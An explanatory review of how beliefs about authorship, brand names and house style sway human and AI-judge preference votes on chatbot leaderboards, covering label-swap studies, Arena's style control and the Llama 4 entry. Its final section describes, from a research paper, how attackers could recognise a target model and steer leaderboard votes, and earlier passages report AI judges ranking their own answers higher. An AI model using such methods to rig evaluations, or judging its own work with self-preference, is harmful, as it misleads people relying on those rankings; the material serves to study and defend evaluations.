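People use quality as a clue to which model wrote a text. The annotators in *M4GT-Bench* told the GPT models apart partly by assuming that GPT-4 wrote better than ChatGPT, and ChatGPT better than text-davinci-003. In the diabetes study, most clinicians gave higher median scores to the answers they believed came from AI. This pattern has at least three possible causes. The clinicians may have credited good answers to the AI, given answers higher scores because they believed the AI had written them, or correctly recognized AI answers that were in fact better.

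The order of the questions affects whether ratings can influence guesses about authorship or the reverse. *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* collected ratings of moral arguments before telling participants that a chatbot had written some of them. The mental health study also asked about authorship last. This order prevents the authorship question from influencing the ratings, but the ratings can still influence the guesses. Asking for the guess first would reverse the problem by making raters think about the author before they vote.

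Wang, Keedy and colleagues also checked whether members of the public who could tell the authors apart rated the answers differently. They found no significant effect, which is mildly reassuring, but the test could have missed a real one. Some people may mark an answer down when they recognize it as AI while others mark it up, which would cancel out in the average. Participants may also not have thought about authorship while rating, since nobody had mentioned AI, whereas voters on a chatbot leaderboard know that two models are competing and may be curious about which ones.

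### Confident wrong guesses

Confidence is a poor sign that a rater has recognized the source. In the study by Russell and colleagues, readers who did little better than chance reported an average confidence of 4.03 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 4.39 for accurate readers. In the study of treatment plans, raters were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong.

One of those raters chose correctly in only 1 of 18 pairs. Random guessing would produce a score that low less than once in a thousand attempts. The rater could apparently tell the two kinds of plan apart but was wrong about which was ChatGPT's.

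People will also choose a source when no choice is correct. Tabach (2026), in *Can Humans Detect AI?*, gave 251 judges pairs of opinion pieces and asked which one a human had written. The writers of both had used the same chatbot, and most had pasted in its text almost unchanged. Half of the writers were warned that software would check their work for AI. The judges picked the warned writers' pieces as human 54.13% of the time, although the two groups' texts did not differ on any feature that Tabach measured. The study used only 41 texts by 21 writers, so a few unusual pieces could account for the gap.

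The index understates how many labels are at risk, because wrong beliefs can change votes too. In the example with an index of 0.30, 70 of the 100 raters thought they knew the author, and 50 of them were right. If all 70 prefer model A, and right and wrong beliefs are equally likely to change a vote, 50 may favor A's answer and 20 may favor the rival's by mistake. A's net advantage reflects the difference of 30, but 70 labels are at risk of being wrong. If 50 raters were right and 50 were wrong, the index would be zero and every label would be at risk.

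Raters may also name the same model in all their wrong guesses. Suppose many raters credit ChatGPT with any answer that has headings and bold key points. They are usually right about the answers ChatGPT wrote, so the index is high for those answers, but they are wrong whenever another model uses the same layout. Checking only ChatGPT's answers would miss this error, so raters' guesses about other models' answers need checking too.

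## Experiments that change the name attached to an answer

Only experiments that change the source label can show that beliefs about authorship change votes, because you can't tell from vote logs whether raters chose an answer because they liked it or because they recognized the model.

### Why researchers use false labels

In the fullest version of the design, researchers randomly assign raters to three groups that compare the same pair of texts. One group sees no source labels, another sees the true labels, and the third sees the labels swapped. If 48% of raters choose a text under its true label and 58% choose it under the other text's label, the labels account for the ten-point difference, apart from chance.

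Comparing true labels with no labels can miss a bias that is present in both groups. Some raters in the unlabeled group may recognize the source from the text, so they already believe what a true label would have led them to believe. A false label can help reveal the bias because it contradicts what these raters would have guessed.

False labels also make an effect easier to detect. Suppose that true names add three percentage points to a model's share of the votes and swapped names subtract three. Researchers would need about 4,400 votes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the three-point gap between true names and no names at the 5% significance level. They would need about 1,100 in each group to detect the six-point gap between true and swapped names with the same probability.

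### Human and AI labels

In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) tested all three conditions on 556 people. They took 30 passages from an English translation of Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which tells the same story about a quarrel on a bus in 99 styles, and had GPT-4 write its own version of each passage in the same style. Every participant read five pairs and chose the passage in each pair that better matched the intended style, such as science fiction or Cockney. The researchers gave the same task to 13 AI judges, language models that rate texts in place of people.

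| Labels shown | People who chose GPT-4's passage | AI judges that chose GPT-4's passage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| True | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Among people, GPT-4's passages did 13.7 percentage points better under Queneau's name than under their own. The labels therefore changed at least one choice in seven, and possibly more, since changes in opposite directions cancel out in the total. Haverals and Martin also express the difference as Cohen's h, a measure of the distance between two proportions:

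h = 2 arcsin √0.615 − 2 arcsin √0.478 ≈ 0.28

The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.19 to 0.37. By the usual convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

The swap overstates the effect blinding would have in this task, because blinding only removes the true names. The difference between true labels and no labels was 7.5 points, about half the difference produced by the swap. This still changed the outcome, since GPT-4 had a small but significant lead without labels and none with true labels.

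The labels, "Human-written, by Queneau (transl. Wright)" and "AI-generated, written by GPT-4", also named the source, so part of the effect may be respect for a literary author. Haverals and Martin got similar results with the neutral labels "Human-authored" and "AI-authored", but they tested these only on AI judges.

One exercise weakly suggests that labels matter less when raters can check an answer. The text had to avoid the letter "e", but GPT-4's version used it nine times. People chose this version 38.7% of the time under its true label and 18.2% of the time under Queneau's name, the reverse of the general pattern. Only 64 people judged this pair, so the reversal may be due to chance.

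The labels shifted the AI judges' choices by 34.3 points, 2.5 times as much as they shifted the human participants' choices, and each of the 13 models showed a larger effect than people did. AI judges are therefore a poor guide to the size of a label effect in people, even when the direction is the same.

*Users Favor LLM-Generated Content -- Until They Know It's AI* (Parshakov, Naidenova and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment with material closer to ordinary chatbot answers. Participants judged answers to popular questions, some written by people and some by AI. The researchers told a random half of the participants where each answer came from. Participants preferred the AI answers overall, but the preference was significantly weaker among those told the source. The experiment had no false labels, so it may understate the bias if some uninformed participants recognized the AI answers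 anyway.

According to *How Do People Perceive AI-Generated Content?*, a summary from the Russian university HSE, the questions came from platforms such as Stack Overflow, where programmers help each other. The bias against AI was strongest among people with technical backgrounds, particularly software developers. If that holds more widely, expertise in a subject does not protect a rater from source bias, which matters for companies that hire programmers to compare answers about code.

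Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024), in *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, found the same tendency in three other tasks: rephrased text, news summaries and persuasive writing. Their raters could not tell human from AI text without labels, but favored text labeled "Human Generated" by a preference score of more than 30%. They favored text with that label even when the researchers had swapped the labels. This shows that a belief about who wrote a text can change raters' votes even when they could not have formed that belief from the text itself.

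Labels do not affect every kind of response. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) tested messages about four policy proposals, which participants read with an AI label, a human label or no label. The labels did not significantly affect how much the messages changed participants' opinions of the policies, regardless of participants' earlier experience with AI.

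The two sets of findings are compatible because the experiments measured different things. A reader can accept an argument about a policy without admiring the writer. Preference raters judge the text itself, as participants did in Haverals and Martin's task, so the experiments on choices between texts are more relevant. The persuasion result still shows that the effect of an authorship label depends on what researchers ask people to do.

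### Names of rival chatbots

A rater may judge the same answer differently under the name ChatGPT than under the name Claude. There appears to be no published randomized study in which people choose between chatbot answers under the true and swapped names of rival brands, so the size of this bias in human raters is unknown. It can't be estimated from the results for human and AI labels, because a general preference for human writing doesn't predict which company's chatbot a person will prefer.

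If raters in a study see the real model names and prefer one chatbot, its answers may be better or its name may be more trusted, and the study can't separate the two. In *Human-AI Interaction* (2026), 24 students on a digital circuits course compared answers by ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, knowing which chatbot had written each one. The researchers showed the names to reproduce how students use these tools in practice.

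The closest experiment on model names compared stronger and weaker models from the same developer. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, had 162 people each work with one of six models, three from OpenAI's GPT family and three from Anthropic's Claude family. Before starting, each person saw a page describing either the real model or a more or less capable one from the same family, so a person using GPT-3.5 might read that they were using GPT-5. Participants then used the model to reproduce an image, write a message applying for a sales job and invent funny acronyms.

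Participants who expected a stronger model than they were getting rated its intelligence at 5.46 on a seven-point scale before using it, compared with 4.79 for those who expected a weaker one. The gap narrowed after the tasks but did not close. The quality of the finished work depended on which model people had actually used, and the description had no significant effect on it. An AI judge scored the work, and it agreed modestly with human raters, about as much as they agreed with each other.

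The methods section puts the first questionnaire before the page about the model, which is hard to reconcile with these results. If that order is right, the page could not have caused the initial gap, and the later narrowing might only be chance differences fading. The order is probably a mistake, because the rest of the paper treats the first ratings as a response to the page, and a gap that large would arise by chance only about once in a thousand experiments.

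Participants' opinions of a model rose or fell depending on whether it had met their expectations, and the measured quality of the work did not predict the change. This suggests that a good reputation can also lose a model votes, since a voter who believes an answer comes from the best model available may judge it more strictly and be disappointed.

Morabito and colleagues claim more than their experiment supports when they conclude that the preference data behind public leaderboards measure expectations at least as much as the models themselves. Every participant read a description with capability scores as well as a name, and none chose between two unnamed answers, as voters on Chatbot Arena do. The researchers did not measure what participants already thought of each model, and they say that the benefit of blinding is an open question.

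The evidence that people react differently to particular brands is better, though it concerns beliefs about facts rather than preferences between answers. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, studied fact-checks by two AI systems that answer questions on the social network X: Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, and Perplexity, made by the search company of the same name. In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, Republicans and Democrats responded differently to Grok's fact-checks when they knew that Grok had written them. Naming Perplexity produced no such split.

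If the same thing happens in preference labeling, the effect of a name depends on who the raters are. The flipped votes could cancel out in a politically balanced pool, but they would shift the ranking in a pool with more members of one party. Researchers testing brand names would therefore need to ask raters about their politics and their usual chatbot, and report the results separately for each group.

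Brand names with no reputation may have little effect. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) introduced participants to a chatbot with an invented name, either DiscoveryAI from an American company or ZhengheAI from a Chinese one. After participants talked with it about a controversial topic, the stated country made no difference to how persuasive it was. This result may not apply to voters who see the names of chatbots they know, because the invented names had no reputation and the experiment measured changes of opinion, which the policy-message study also found to be insensitive to labels.

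### Evidence from AI judges

Researchers have swapped the names of rival chatbots in experiments with AI models as judges. These experiments show that a name can affect a verdict, but Haverals and Martin's comparison is a reason not to assume the effect is the same size in people.

In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude each write short blog posts for the same ten titles. The three models then judged all the posts with no names attached, with true names and with two arrangements of false names. They picked the best post for each title and rated every post for coherence, informativeness and conciseness.

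False names moved the share of votes for the best post by up to 50 percentage points. As a judge, Claude chose its own posts 46.7% of the time without names, 60% under its own name, and 18.5% under Gemini's name. Gemini chose its own posts 11.3% of the time under its own name and 51.4% under Claude's, so a preference for its own name cannot explain its votes. In general, the name Claude raised a post's chances and the name Gemini lowered them, whichever model was judging.

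The ratings moved much less than the votes, by at most 12 percentage points, as one would expect when the posts are close in quality. If a judge rates three posts at 86, 85 and 84, taking three points off the first one puts it last, and the vote goes to the second. A slight bias could likewise have a large effect on human votes between two well-matched chatbots. The exact figures deserve little weight, though, because they come from repeated judgments of only 30 posts.

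In a medical experiment, also with AI judges, showing the names had hardly any effect on a different kind of bias. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, studied self-preference, the tendency of a model to rate its own answers more highly than other judges do. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answered questions that practicing doctors had submitted. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question. For each answer, the researchers calculated

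self-preference = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the model that wrote it

Self-preference is the average rank that the other judges give an answer minus the rank given by the model that wrote it. If the other judges place an answer fourth on average and its writer places it second, the self-preference is 2. Rank 1 is the best, so a positive result means that the model ranked its own answer higher than the others did. All eight judges rank the same text, so the subtraction removes any advantage that a model gains by writing better answers.

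On a sample of 200 questions, self-preference averaged +1.24 places with the names hidden. When the researchers showed the true names, it fell slightly to +1.15, a change of −0.094 places (95% confidence interval −0.148 to −0.040). Hiding the names therefore did not reduce the bias. GPT-5.6 Sol showed the largest self-preference, placing its own answers almost three places higher than the other judges did in both conditions.

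The bias must have come from the answers themselves. Each model may favor the layout, wording or kind of evidence it would have used. It may also recognize its own writing, although the judges were told not to work out which model had written what. Either way, hiding the names leaves the bias in place. A human rater who is used to how her daily chatbot organizes answers could favor that organization in a blind comparison for the same reason. Only changing the answers could remove that advantage, and this might also make them less useful.

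This experiment does not show that names are harmless, even for AI judges. Suppose all eight judges move Claude's answer up one place when they see the names. The final ranking changes, but self-preference stays the same, because Claude's ranking of its own answer and the other judges' average ranking of it improve by the same amount. The shared liking for Claude's name that Saraf and colleagues found would mostly cancel out in the same way, so both results can be right.

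The medical study also does not show which judges were more accurate, because doctors had not finished reviewing the answers and Ansari and colleagues could compare the AI judges only with each other. A model that ranks its own answer highly may occasionally have noticed a clinical point that the other judges missed.

### A printed name and a private suspicion

The results above are unsuitable as estimates of bias in blind votes, because raters in ordinary blinded work see no label and can only suspect who wrote an answer.

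A label reaches every rater, and most will believe it. A suspicion occurs only to some, and some of those will be wrong. Imagine that printing the true names would add 10 percentage points to a popular model's share of the votes, and that swapping them would take 10 away. In the blind version, the raters guess as in the earlier example of the blinding index, with 50 of 100 right and 20 wrong. If each guess had the full force of a printed name, the popular model would gain

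10 × (0.50 − 0.20) = 3 points

The estimated gain from blinding is the label effect multiplied by the blinding index. Raters who are unsure of their guesses would presumably act on them less often, which would make the actual gain smaller.

A label also prompts people to think about authorship when they otherwise might not. A participant who sees "AI-generated" above one passage and a writer's name above another may decide that the researchers want her to consider the source, a hint that a voter reading two unlabeled recipes doesn't get.

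The simple calculation could be too low because the people most likely to recognize a chatbot are those who use it every day, and they may also have the strongest feelings about it. A label experiment averages their reactions with those of people who hardly know the brand. If regular users respond twice as strongly as the average participant and make most of the correct guesses, the gain in blind votes would be larger than the gain calculated from the average label effect.

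Raters do not always believe a printed label. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) attached human, AI and mixed source labels to comments, and some participants rejected the stated source because the style did not fit their idea of how people or machines write. Swapped labels would have less effect for the same reason if a regular user of Claude saw one of its typical answers labeled Gemini. She might trust her own judgment over the label, or suspect a trick and stop paying attention to labels.

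An experiment closer to real blinded work would add one chatbot's habitual opening phrase to an answer instead of attaching a name, leave the rest unchanged, and ask raters after they voted who they thought had written it. Some raters might still choose the answer because they liked the phrase, without connecting it to any model. To rule that out, the researchers would need a comparison group that had never used the chatbot and so could not recognize the phrase.

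## What recorded votes show about familiar styles

Arena has logged millions of votes that people cast in ordinary use, far more than any experiment has collected. Its researchers have used these votes to measure how strongly a response's length, layout and tone correlate with winning.

### How style control works

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced style control after users asked why GPT-4o mini, a small model, ranked so high and Claude so low. The ordinary Bradley-Terry fit gives each model one number. Style control also fits a number, called a coefficient, for each of four features of an answer: its length in tokens and its counts of lists, headings and bold passages. With a and b as the numbers for models A and B, the formula becomes

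P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a − s))

Here s is the total advantage that A's answer gets from its style. With the coefficients that LMSYS published,

s = 0.249 × length + 0.031 × lists + 0.024 × headings + 0.019 × bold

Each word in this line stands for the difference between the two answers on that feature. To calculate it, LMSYS starts from the ratio

(A − B) / (A + B)

Dividing the difference in length by the sum of the lengths gives a 20-token gap less weight between long answers than between short ones. The ratio is 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, and 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20. The method is cruder for counts of features such as headings, because one heading against none gives the same ratio as twenty against none.

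LMSYS then normalizes the ratios to make the coefficients comparable, but does not define this step in the post. The usual method is to divide by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the ratio varies between pairs of answers. Take two answers with the same formatting, one of 600 tokens and one of 400, and suppose that the standard deviation is 0.25. The ratio is 200/1,000 = 0.2, so

s = 0.249 × 0.2 / 0.25 ≈ 0.20

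If the models are equally strong, the longer answer should win about 55% of the time, as if its model were rated 35 points higher. One normalized unit of length is worth 43 points, while one unit each of lists, headings and bold text is worth 13 points combined.

The fit can separate style from strength because the same model writes longer answers than its rival on some prompts and shorter ones on others. If model A wins 60% of votes when its answer is one unit longer than model B's and 50% when it is one unit shorter, it would win about 55% at equal length, which is its strength after the correction. If A writes the longer answer in 80% of comparisons, its uncorrected win rate is 58%, and style control cuts its lead from 56 Elo points to 35.

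Style control cannot correct for a habit that never varies. If one model opens every answer with the same phrase and no other model uses it, the log has no votes on that model's answers without the phrase, so any votes the phrase wins or loses stay in the model's score. The effect of recognition stays there too. If voters recognize a popular model in a steady 30% of comparisons and favor it, as in the earlier example, style control would remove almost none of the gain of about 21 points, so it is no substitute for blinding.

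### Changes in the ranking

In August 2024, style control moved several small models down in the rankings and most of the Claude models up. LMSYS also controlled for length alone and for formatting alone. The table gives the overall rank of selected models under each version. Models can share a rank.

| Model | No correction | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
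| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Grok-2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

Claude 3 Opus rose mostly because of the correction for formatting, which fits Sun and colleagues' finding that many of Claude's answers have no headings or bold text. On prompts that LMSYS classed as hard, Claude 3 Opus rose from 14th to 7th, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved from 2nd to a tie for 1st, and GPT-4o mini fell from 4th to 11th. Llama 3.1 405B stayed 6th overall and gained only one place on hard prompts, although LMSYS describes it as rising substantially too.

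Length matters most in these fits. Adding it to the formula lowers the coefficient for lists from 0.111 to 0.031, because lists tend to appear in long answers and the higher coefficient partly reflected length.

In April 2025, the platform extended the correction to emoji and tone. In LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, the AI model Gemini 2.0 Flash sorted the chatbots' answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. People still cast the votes.

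| Feature | August 2024 | April 2025, with tone and emoji |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.238 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.020 |
| Headings | 0.024 | 0.029 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.014 |
| Emoji | not included | −0.004 |
| Very positive tone | not included | 0.029 |
| Positive tone | not included | 0.015 |
| Neutral tone | not included | −0.026 |
| Negative tone | not included | −0.043 |
| Very negative tone | not included | −0.003 |

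Emoji made almost no difference once the formula included tone and the other features. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.7, which writes more neutrally, rose.

LMArena also reports that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. This figure does not include LMArena's correction for which models wrote the answers. LMArena introduced that correction because newer models seemed more expressive than older ones, so part of the 64% may reflect newer models giving better answers. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, which LMArena attributes to prompts such as "Roast me", where the user wants an insult.

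In 2026, Arena still publishes its text, image-understanding, search and document rankings both with and without style control, but it does not apply the correction everywhere by default. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that the search ranking went back to the ordinary Bradley-Terry fit in August 2025 because style affected votes on search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat. A style coefficient estimated on one kind of task is therefore an unreliable guide to another.

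Scale AI, which supplies human ratings to AI developers, runs a rival ranking. The company's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a correction for length, formatting and loading time. Including loading time is sensible because a slow answer may annoy a voter, and an unusually slow or fast one could hint at which model is writing.

### Models trained to sound like ChatGPT

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) shows how well a model can do by copying a familiar style. The researchers trained small open models on people's conversations with ChatGPT, then showed 71 paid raters pairs of answers to 255 prompts. Each pair had one answer from ChatGPT and one from an imitation model, in random order and without names. Three raters judged each pair, and the majority decided. The raters judged about 70% of the best imitation model's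 answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better.

The imitation model closely copied ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA model also used one 13% of the time and the imitation model 81%, close to the 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT itself. The share of answers that GPT-4 judged authoritative in tone rose from 57% to 98% after the training.

Accuracy did not improve. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the larger LLaMA model scored 20 before this training and 15 afterwards, while ChatGPT scored 31. One imitation answer about two methods for training AI systems was completely wrong, though it had the same structure as ChatGPT's answer. Both had an overview, a list of differences and a summary. Gudibande and colleagues conclude that raters who lack expertise or have little time can miss errors in confident, well-organized text.

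The raters failed to notice a difference in accuracy when both answers had ChatGPT's style. Because style gave neither answer much of an advantage, the result doesn't prove that raters prefer style to accuracy, though it is often read that way. The 70% also includes pairs that the raters judged equal. The factual questions were a separate test, so a lower score on them does not establish how many of the 255 answers contained errors.

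There is also some evidence that the raters noticed quality. Their approval soon leveled off as the researchers added more ChatGPT conversations, but it rose when the researchers started from a larger and more capable model. Style alone would not explain that rise.

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji tested style against accuracy more directly by having AI write answers that contained factual errors, were too short or had bad grammar. Crowd workers, experts and AI judges then judged the answers. Factual errors lowered ratings less than shortness or bad grammar did. This is stronger evidence that presentation can outweigh accuracy, because the researchers controlled which flaw each answer had. But the size of the effect depends on how serious they made each flaw, and a short answer may also leave out something the reader needs.

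The raters in the imitation study could have mistaken the imitation model for ChatGPT, though Gudibande and colleagues do not report asking them. But both answers were in the same style, so a rater who liked ChatGPT would have had little reason to favor either one. Recognizing the style would have affected votes more if the imitation model had been compared with a chatbot that had a different style.

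### The Llama 4 entry

When Meta announced its Llama 4 models on 5 April 2025, it advertised a high leaderboard rating of 1,417 for Llama 4 Maverick (*The Llama 4 herd*, 2025). An "experimental chat version" achieved that rating. Meta had tuned this version for conversation, and it was a different model from the standard Maverick that people could download.

After complaints, LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, including the prompts, answers and votes. In a statement reproduced by the programmer and blogger Willison (2025), LMArena wrote that Meta should have made clear that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena also promised to test the standard version and tighten its policies. In the published comparisons, the experimental version tended to write longer answers with more formatting and many emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's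 Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

The experimental version ranked second without style control and fifth with it. By 12 April, the standard version ranked 32nd. If length and formatting explained the whole difference between the two versions, style control should have brought the experimental one much closer to 32nd. The remaining gap probably reflects tone and other features that style control did not adjust for, as well as real differences in content. The Decoder notes that many models had nearly equal scores, so a gap of thirty places can overstate the difference in win rates.

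Meta did not clearly break a rule. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out, despite its title, that the leaderboard did not specifically forbid customized versions and that the entry had "Experimental" in its name. Meta told a reporter that it tries out many variants. Its announcement was still misleading to developers who wanted to know how good the downloadable model was.

Brand loyalty is unlikely to explain the high rank. Meta had not released the experimental version, so voters could not have learned its habits from daily use. Some may have mistaken it for another chatbot with a similar tone, but the simpler explanation is that many liked the way it wrote. The case suggests that a style can win many votes without being familiar.

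### What a style coefficient combines

A positive coefficient for headings means that answers with more headings than their rivals tend to win more often, after allowing for the models' strength and the other features. At least four things can produce it:

- Voters may enjoy the look of an answer with headings, even when it is no more useful.
- Headings may make the answer easier to read or search, which is a real advantage.
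- A model may use headings when it has more to say, so that the better answers happen to have them.
- Voters may recognize a favorite chatbot by its headings.

LMSYS acknowledges that its analysis is observational, and gives an example of how quality can be mistaken for style. An answer that works through a problem step by step is longer than one that only states the result, and may also be correct more often.

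Suppose that voters don't care about length at all but prefer answers that show the steps. These answers are always one unit longer, and win 70% of votes against answers without the steps. If the formula includes length but not whether an answer shows its steps, the fitted coefficient for length is

ln(0.70 / 0.30) ≈ 0.85

When a model shows its steps more often than its rivals, style control treats the whole advantage as an effect of length, and so removes a difference in quality from the ranking.

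The coefficient can also understate how much voters like length. If concise answers tend to be better thought out, their higher quality partly offsets voters' preference for length in the recorded votes. LMSYS planned randomized trials to address these problems. Eight months later, LMArena described its analysis of tone as observational too.

Averaging can also obscure the effect of recognition on votes. If headings remind voters of a chatbot that half of them like and half dislike, the gains and losses cancel out and the coefficient for headings stays near zero. The small coefficients for formatting are therefore weak evidence against recognition.

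### Whether a style effect is a bias

People who consider the effect a bias can cite the imitation study. A voter who chooses a confident, tidy answer because she missed an error in it would probably change her vote if someone pointed the error out, so her vote reflects a mistake about quality. The Llama 4 case also raises a practical worry, because a developer can tune one version of a model for votes and release another.

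Those who regard a preference for style as legitimate can reply that a voter who picks a clear layout would usually pick it again after checking the facts, as would someone who asks for a roast and picks the rudest answer. On this view, style control estimates how models would rank if they all wrote alike, which is of little use to someone choosing between chatbots that write differently.

Both sides could accept a test in which raters have time and help to verify two answers before choosing. If they still chose the better formatted answer, the formatting would count as a benefit to them. If that answer lost most of its advantage, the formatting would have been hiding errors. Correcting for length and headings after the vote can't distinguish these cases, because the formula applies the same coefficient to a heading that helps the reader and one that hides a weak argument.

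Using a single coefficient also assumes that voters share a taste. The four students whose ratings Zhao and colleagues collected barely agreed on how well answers were organized. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect agreement, they scored between −11 and 7 across four pairs of models, so an average correction may suit few readers. Publishing the ranking with and without the correction, as Arena does, at least lets readers choose and shows them how much a model's position depends on length and formatting.

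### Separating liking from recognition

Arena's closest evidence of a direct effect of house style comes from an experiment that began in March 2026. Arena turned 10% of its direct-chat sessions, in which a visitor talks to a single model, into comparisons between two randomly chosen models. A model had an advantage if it came from the same organization as the model that had written the earlier part of the conversation. In May 2026, Arena added a term to its formula to remove this advantage, and another to remove a tendency to favor the answer on the left.

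Recognition is a plausible cause of the advantage, since the visitor has just read several answers in that organization's style and can compare the new ones with them. There are at least two other possibilities. Visitors who start a chat with one company's model may already like how its models write, and a model may be better at continuing a conversation that a closely related model began. Arena's changelog does not give the size of the advantage, so it can't be compared with the coefficients for length and formatting.

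Arena could rule out one of these explanations by randomly assigning the model used in the opening part of the chat. Visitors would then, on average, have no existing preference for that model's developer. If the advantage persisted, it would have to come from the conversation itself, such as a familiar style or a smoother continuation.

Putting a well-known style on a lesser-known model's answers may not show whether voters like the style or favor the model they associate with it. The imitation study made a similar comparison. A voter who recognizes ChatGPT's style will credit ChatGPT with the imitation's answers too, so the style could win as many votes for the unknown model as for ChatGPT under either explanation. To separate the two, researchers would need to ask voters who they thought had written each answer.

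Comparing votes from a chatbot's regular users with votes from people who have never used it can help show whether recognition affects preferences, because people who have never used it can like its headings but can't recognize them. If headings in that chatbot's style won 58% of votes from regular users and 53% from people who had never used it, the five-point difference would include any effect of recognition. It would also include differences in taste, since people may choose a chatbot because they like its style, or come to like the style through use. Giving both groups the same prompts would at least keep differences in prompts from affecting the comparison.

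Vote logs seldom contain the information needed for this comparison. With the voter identifiers that Chen and colleagues used, researchers can tell how often someone votes on Arena, but not which chatbot she uses at work. A short question after the vote would provide that information.

Style control gives headings the same coefficient whichever model uses them. Researchers could also fit a separate coefficient for each developer to existing data and see whether headings help some brands more than others. If raters simply like headings, the coefficients should be similar across developers, but if raters recognize brands by their headings, the coefficients should be higher for popular brands and lower for unpopular ones. Different coefficients would not prove recognition, because some developers' models may just write better headings. Liu (2026) has already analyzed 140,000 Arena comparisons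 to study why models win, so the public data are large enough to attempt this analysis.

A researcher could also take a model that Arena first tested under a codename and compare its results against the same rivals before and after release. If the developer had not altered the model, its style would be the same in both periods, but voters would have had a chance to learn that style only after release. Since September 2025, Arena has marked such a model's score as "preliminary" after release until enough new votes come in, because prompts and votes may change after the launch. To keep a change in prompts from distorting the result, the researcher could compare votes on similar prompts and look for a growing advantage among people who had started using the new model.

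## Deliberate vote steering on anonymous leaderboards

Vote steering means voting for or against a recognized model regardless of the quality of its answer. A fan who recognizes her favorite chatbot's style and votes for it is steering on a small scale. Someone who wants to change a ranking can use software to do this thousands of times. The model they want to promote or demote is called the target.

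Hiding model names is a leaderboard's first protection against vote steering. If Arena showed the names before the vote, anyone could vote for the target model every time it appeared. Voters who can't tell which answer is the target's can only add random votes, which add noise to the whole ranking without favoring one model. This protection fails if voters can recognize the target from its answers.

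### Finding the target

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang et al., 2025) tested how well an attacker could recognize a target among 22 models from Chatbot Arena. The simplest method was to ask "Who are you?", and more than 90% of each model's replies included its family name or developer. Arena discards votes from conversations that reveal a model's identity, so the researchers also trained small classifiers to recognize models from ordinary answers.

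For each prompt, the experiment used 50 answers from the target model and 50 from other models. Programs were trained on 80% of these answers to recognize the target's, then tested on the rest. A program that used only how often each word appeared was right 92% to 96% of the time on English prompts, compared with 50% for guessing. With the most revealing kinds of prompt, accuracy passed 95% for most of the models. A program that used only the number of words in an answer was right 67% to 78% of the time.

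A developer who wants to promote its own model can recognize that model's answers in ways other attackers can't. Zhao and colleagues tested a method that measures how likely the target model would have been to write each word of an answer, which requires inside access to the model. The method recognized 91% to 100% of the answers by three open models and correctly rejected 87% to 90% of the answers by others. A developer could also watermark its model's text with a hidden statistical pattern. Huang and colleagues therefore consider it far easier for a developer to promote its own model than to demote a rival.

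### How many votes it takes

To estimate the number of votes needed, Huang and colleagues simulated attacks on a copy of Arena's records, which held 1,670,250 votes from 477,322 people. The simulated attacker voted only after detecting the target model in a comparison. The detector missed the target 5% of the time and mistook other models for it 5% of the time. The researchers recalculated the ranking after every 1,000 comparisons. The table shows their results for the five leading models at the time.

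| Model and starting rank | Existing votes | Votes to rise one place | Votes to fall one place | Votes to reach first | Comparisons to reach first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest), 1st | 14,514 | – | 557 | – | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (experimental), 2nd | 20,071 | 696 | 454 | 696 | 45,000 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024), 3rd | 77,509 | 903 | 3,125 | 1,668 | 110,000 |
| GPT-4o mini, 4th | 19,307 | 1,236 | 163 | 1,880 | 120,000 |
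| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 5th | 47,703 | 322 | not reported | 3,127 | 206,000 |

According to the paper, moving a model one place takes fewer than 1,000 votes. That holds for six of the eight one-place moves in the table. The largest exception is GPT-4o, which took 3,125 votes to move from third to fourth, partly because it already had so many votes. Models near the bottom had fewer votes and were easier to move. Raising LLaMA-13B four places from last (129th) took 381 votes, while raising Claude 3.5 Sonnet four places took 3,127.

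The number of comparisons is a better measure of the work. If 129 models are roughly equally likely to be selected, each appears in about 1.6% of comparisons. An attacker promoting Claude would therefore have to go through about 206,000 comparisons to cast 3,127 useful votes.

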